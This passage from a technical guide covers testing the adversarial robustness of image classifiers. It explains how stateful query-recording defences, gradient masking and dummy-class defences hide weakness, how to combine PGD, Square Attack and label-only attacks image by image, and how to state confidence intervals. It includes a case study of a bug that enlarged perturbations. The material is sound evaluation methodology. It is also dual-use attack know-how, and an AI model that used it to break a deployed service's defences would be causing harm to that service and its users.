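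Random scaling of the logits, the dashed line and gradient confusion are, like AAA, meant to leave the label unchanged. A white-box tester should therefore read the logits before the defence changes the scores, and an outsider can use a label-only attack. Noise on the input or the logits can change the label, so an outsider then needs an attack that tolerates such changes, such as PopSkipJump.

### Defences that record queries

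An attack usually sends many slightly different versions of the same image, which ordinary users seldom do. A *stateful* defence records past queries and looks for this pattern. When it finds the pattern, the service can reject the query or suspend the account. *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) tested several recent stateful defences and found that claims of their 100% robustness to query-based attacks were unsupported.

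Like a penalty for flagged queries, a recorder can make an attack harder for an outsider, but it does not change white-box robust accuracy. If a developer reports high accuracy under a query-only attack with the recorder running, the figure measures how well the service detects attacks. The tester should repeat the attack on the classifier alone before drawing conclusions about the model.

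## Running the full test and judging the report

No attack works well on every model, so a full test runs several and compares their results. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) provides a checklist of common mistakes in such tests, and the procedure below follows much of its advice.

1. Write down the threat model: the distance, the perturbation budget, what counts as an error, what the attacker knows and how the model uses randomness. Pick the test images at random and measure accuracy on them without an attack.
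2. Run a strong gradient attack, such as PGD on a logit loss, through the complete defence from about ten random starting points.
3. Run the diagnostic comparisons, including the one with an unlimited budget.
4. Run one score-based and one label-only attack on the same images at the same perturbation budget.
5. If any part of the defence has no useful derivative, or the results point to masking, repair the gradient and repeat steps 2 and 3.
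6. Give every attack more steps, restarts or queries until its success curve levels off.
7. Save the altered images, check them with a separate program and combine the results image by image.

Nobody can test a robustness claim that comes without a threat model. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out from queries. New random numbers for each query meet both conditions, but a fixed vector added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows what output to expect can find the vector by subtraction. The tester must also stay within the threat model. If a claim covers changes of up to 1.5 in Euclidean distance, an adversarial example at a distance of 3 does not refute it.

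Testers should run the gradient attack both to lower the score of the correct class and, separately, to raise the score of a chosen wrong class, because either search can succeed where the other fails.

When an attack finds few errors, the tester needs evidence that the attack works. They can get this by running the same code on the model without its defensive parts, or with its random draws fixed. If the attack fails there too, it is probably at fault.

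In step 4, it is better to start with a random sample of all the images than with only those that survived PGD. Using only the survivors saves queries, but it hides whether the query-only attack works at all. If the attack breaks few of the images that PGD broke, its failure on the others is weak evidence that the model is robust.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on about a hundred images. If random noise finds an adversarial example that the other attacks missed, those attacks can be improved. They warn against treating a completed checklist as proof that a defence works, since a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

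### Combining the attacks image by image

Let $c_a(x_i)$ be 1 if the model still classifies image $i$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it does not. For $n$ images, the *per-input worst-case accuracy* is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a c_a(x_i).$$

An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. In the invented example below, the model classifies all ten images correctly without an attack, and a cross means that the attack succeeded on that image.

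| Attack | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | × | × | × | × | | | | | | | 60% |
| Square Attack | | | × | × | × | × | × | | | | 50% |
| HopSkipJump | | × | | | × | | | × | | | 70% |
| All three | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | 20% |

Only images 9 and 10 survive all three attacks, so robust accuracy on this set is at most 20%. Reporting only the strongest single attack would give 50%.

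The results for individual images also help with diagnosis. PGD failed on images 5 to 8, but a query-only attack broke each of them. When the gradients are sound, very few images should follow this pattern. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking what these images have in common, which may show why the gradient attack fails.

The gap is usually smaller than in this example. On the Mądry model, AutoAttack's four attacks together lowered accuracy by only 0.24 points more than the strongest attack alone.

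Combining results needs more care when the model is random. Suppose a model labels an unaltered image correctly 95% of the time. It has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 independent runs. A tester who counted any mistake as a successful attack could therefore record an adversarial example where none exists. Using the majority label over several runs avoids this.

### How much of the result is chance

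A test uses a sample of images, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. If a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ randomly chosen images survives, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

Suppose 200 of 500 images survive, so $\hat{p}$ is 0.4. The standard error is 0.0219 and the margin is 4.3 points, which gives an interval from 35.7% to 44.3%. This interval doesn't account for a weak attack. A stronger attack might break more of the images, so 44.3% is a reasonable upper limit on the true robust accuracy, but the true value could be below 35.7%.

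Near 50% accuracy, the margin is about 10 points for 100 images, 3 for 1,000 and 1 for 10,000. The formula fails when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If the model misclassifies all 500 images under attack, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a sensible upper limit on accuracy is about $3/n$, or 0.6%.

Repeating a test on the same images doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of images. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* used 100 images and ten runs, and reports 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. If every run used the same images, that deviation reflects only the randomness of the defence and the attack. The formula gives a margin of 9.5 points for the choice of images.

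When two attacks run on the same images, the tester should calculate an interval for the difference between them. If $b$ images fall only to the second attack and $c$ only to the first, the margin on the difference is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose the model still classifies 40% of 500 images correctly after the first attack and 37% after the second, which breaks every image the first one broke and 15 more. The confidence intervals for the two accuracies overlap, but comparing the attacks image by image gives a difference of 3 points with a margin of error of only 1.5.

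### What the report must state

A reader needs the settings of each attack to judge whether a failure means anything.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Norm and perturbation budget | The distance, the limit and the range of valid pixel values |
| Images | How many, how the tester chose them, and accuracy without an attack |
| Attack settings | The loss, the goal, the step size and the number of steps |
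| Queries | The limit per image, and the success rate at several points below it |
| Restarts | How many, and how the tester combined them |
| Difference step | Every value tried, and how many differences were exactly zero |
| Randomness | What the defence draws at random, how many draws the attack averaged, and how the tester judged varying labels |
| Starting points | For a label-only attack, whether it began from noise, other test images or transferred images, and how many it tried |
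| Failures | Inputs with no starting point, runs that crashed, and how the tester counted them |

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of nearly identical ones. They also ask defenders to release their code and trained weights, with a one-line command that classifies an input. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them.

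### A bug that enlarged the perturbations

A report can list every setting and still be wrong because of a programming error. In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, an adaptive attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" appeared to cut accuracy to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. In December 2024, Fort, one of the defence's two designers, tried to reproduce the attack with his own code, which tracked the size of every change. His results did not match, and he traced the difference to a programming error in the attackers' code.

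The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds. Within each round, the code kept every pixel within 8/255 of that round's starting image. But each new round started from the previous round's output instead of the original image. A pixel with a brightness of 100 could therefore rise to 108 in the first round, 116 in the second and 124 in the third. When Fort replicated the code, the largest changes after the first four rounds were about 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 brightness steps. Twenty rounds allowed up to 160, and one attacked image he published had a change of about 83.

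The attackers acknowledged the mistake within days. In their original results, adding restarts reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 19.8% to 3.5%, but much of that drop probably came from the oversized changes. The corrected attack still reduced accuracy to 10.9%, so the defence was much weaker than its designers reported, though not as weak as it first appeared.

A size check inside the attack might have missed the error by comparing each image with the same wrong starting point. A separate script avoids this problem if it shares no code with the attack and checks the saved adversarial examples against the original images, loaded from the dataset.

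```
for each test image i:
    x = original image i, from the dataset
    z = saved image i, or x if every attack failed
    valid = (largest change from x to z is at most eps)
            and (every pixel value of z is between 0 and 1)
    if not valid: report an error
    else: broken[i] = (label(z) is not the correct label)
```

The size check needs a tiny tolerance for rounding. If several attacks saved versions of the same input, the script should check each one and count the input as broken if any valid version is misclassified.

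Bugs can also make a model look safer than it is. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient attacks, found that critical errors in software libraries stop some attacks from running properly. The script above cannot detect these errors, because an attack that never ran leaves nothing to check. Running the same code on an undefended model can reveal them.

### Reading a low success rate

A correctly programmed attack can still be too weak to find many errors. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024, revised February 2026) ran more than a dozen query and transfer attacks on defended ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. The main tests used 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives success rates in per cent for four adversarially trained models. SignFlip uses only labels, and BASES uses queries to adjust a combination of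 substitute models.

| Model | AutoAttack | Square Attack | SignFlip | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.9 | 15.1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.0 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is a good defence against outsiders, and that robustness to AutoAttack roughly predicts robustness to attacks that don't use gradients. These findings are useful to someone who runs a public service. But a tester who used only Square Attack on Swin-L would have concluded that about 91% of the images withstood attack, when AutoAttack had already shown that at most 74% did.

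The query limit may explain part of the gap, since Square Attack and SignFlip had only 1,000 queries per image, while AutoAttack gives Square Attack 5,000. A tester cannot correct for the gap by multiplying a Square Attack result by three, because the ratio depends on the model. The study did not cover random or obfuscated defences, so it does not show how the attacks would compare on a masked model.

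The choice of substitute models mattered even more for BASES. When Djilani and colleagues replaced ordinary substitutes with adversarially trained ones, its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%. The target was the same, so the low figure reflected a poor choice of substitutes. One of the new substitutes was a smaller model from the same family as Swin-L, and an outside attacker may not have a model that similar to the target.

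Extra queries noticeably helped at least one attack, although the study describes their effect as negligible. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, doubling the queries for TREMBA, another attack that uses substitutes, raised its success rate on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 32.7% to 37.8%. This suggests that its success rate had not levelled off.

*RobustBlack* also shows why a report should give the settings beside every figure. One passage links a 79% success rate for Square Attack to a budget of 16/255 and twice the queries, while another presents 79% as the rate before adversarial training reduced it to 16%. It is unclear whether the 79% was measured on the defended model or the undefended one.

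### Standard suites and adaptive attacks

A standard suite's main advantage is that it leaves the tester few choices. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks. A defender cannot weaken the suite by choosing a bad step size, and two teams that test the same model should get similar results. This consistency makes AutoAttack suitable for ranking models, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that RobustBench uses it as its standard tool. Running it also takes far less work than designing a new attack.

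The disadvantage is that its designers could prepare only for defences they knew about. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, describe a defence that defeats AutoAttack without relying on bad gradients. The network has two outputs for every class, a real one and a dummy. Training pushes adversarial images of cats into "dummy cat", and the model then reports "dummy cat" as "cat". If there are $K$ classes and the correct one is $y$, with logit $z_y$ and dummy logit $z_{y+K}$, a successful attack must achieve

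$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i.$$

AutoAttack's only objective is to push $z_y$ below the highest other logit. Suppose it changes an image so that "cat" scores 2, "dummy cat" scores 6 and "dog" scores 3. This meets the objective, but the model still predicts "cat" because it counts "dummy cat" as "cat".

Yu and colleagues designed an attack that lowers both cat scores, giving more weight to whichever is harder to beat. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it cut one such defence's accuracy to 29.52%, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack. Repairing the gradient would not have helped AutoAttack, because it was optimising the wrong objective. A label-only attack would have had the right objective automatically, since it uses only the model's final answer, but it might have needed many queries.

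Adaptive attacks have drawbacks too. Their results depend on the attacker's skill and effort, so they are hard to compare between models. They also require new code, which can contain bugs. The bug that enlarged the perturbations was in code written for one defence. Defenders who design the adaptive attack themselves have little incentive to make it strong.

Both the suite and adaptive attacks are worth running. The suite lets readers compare the model with others and can refute a robustness claim with little effort. On an ordinary adversarially trained network, its result is probably close to what a specialist would find, but a good score is weaker evidence of robustness the more unusual the defence is. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* adds that breaking a new defence now seldom takes new ideas, only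 patient use of known ones. Defenders therefore have little excuse for not doing that work themselves.

### What each pattern of results permits

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| A separate script confirms an attack's adversarial examples | The model is not robust on those inputs, whatever the other attacks found |
| PGD fails on some inputs even with an unlimited perturbation budget | PGD is not working properly, so high accuracy under it is weak evidence of robustness |
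| Query-only attacks break many inputs that PGD missed | The gradients are probably masked, and the true robust accuracy may be well below the combined figure |
| PGD is strongest, the other attacks add almost nothing, and all the curves are level | There is no sign of masking, and the combined figure is a credible upper bound |
| The tester can run only query-only attacks, and few succeed | The model resists those attacks at that number of queries, but its white-box robustness is unknown |
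| An attack breaks the plain classifier but fails when the service alters scores or blocks queries | The service hinders that attack, but the classifier is not robust |
| A standard suite leaves high accuracy on a new kind of defence | The claim is provisional until strong adaptive attacks have also failed |
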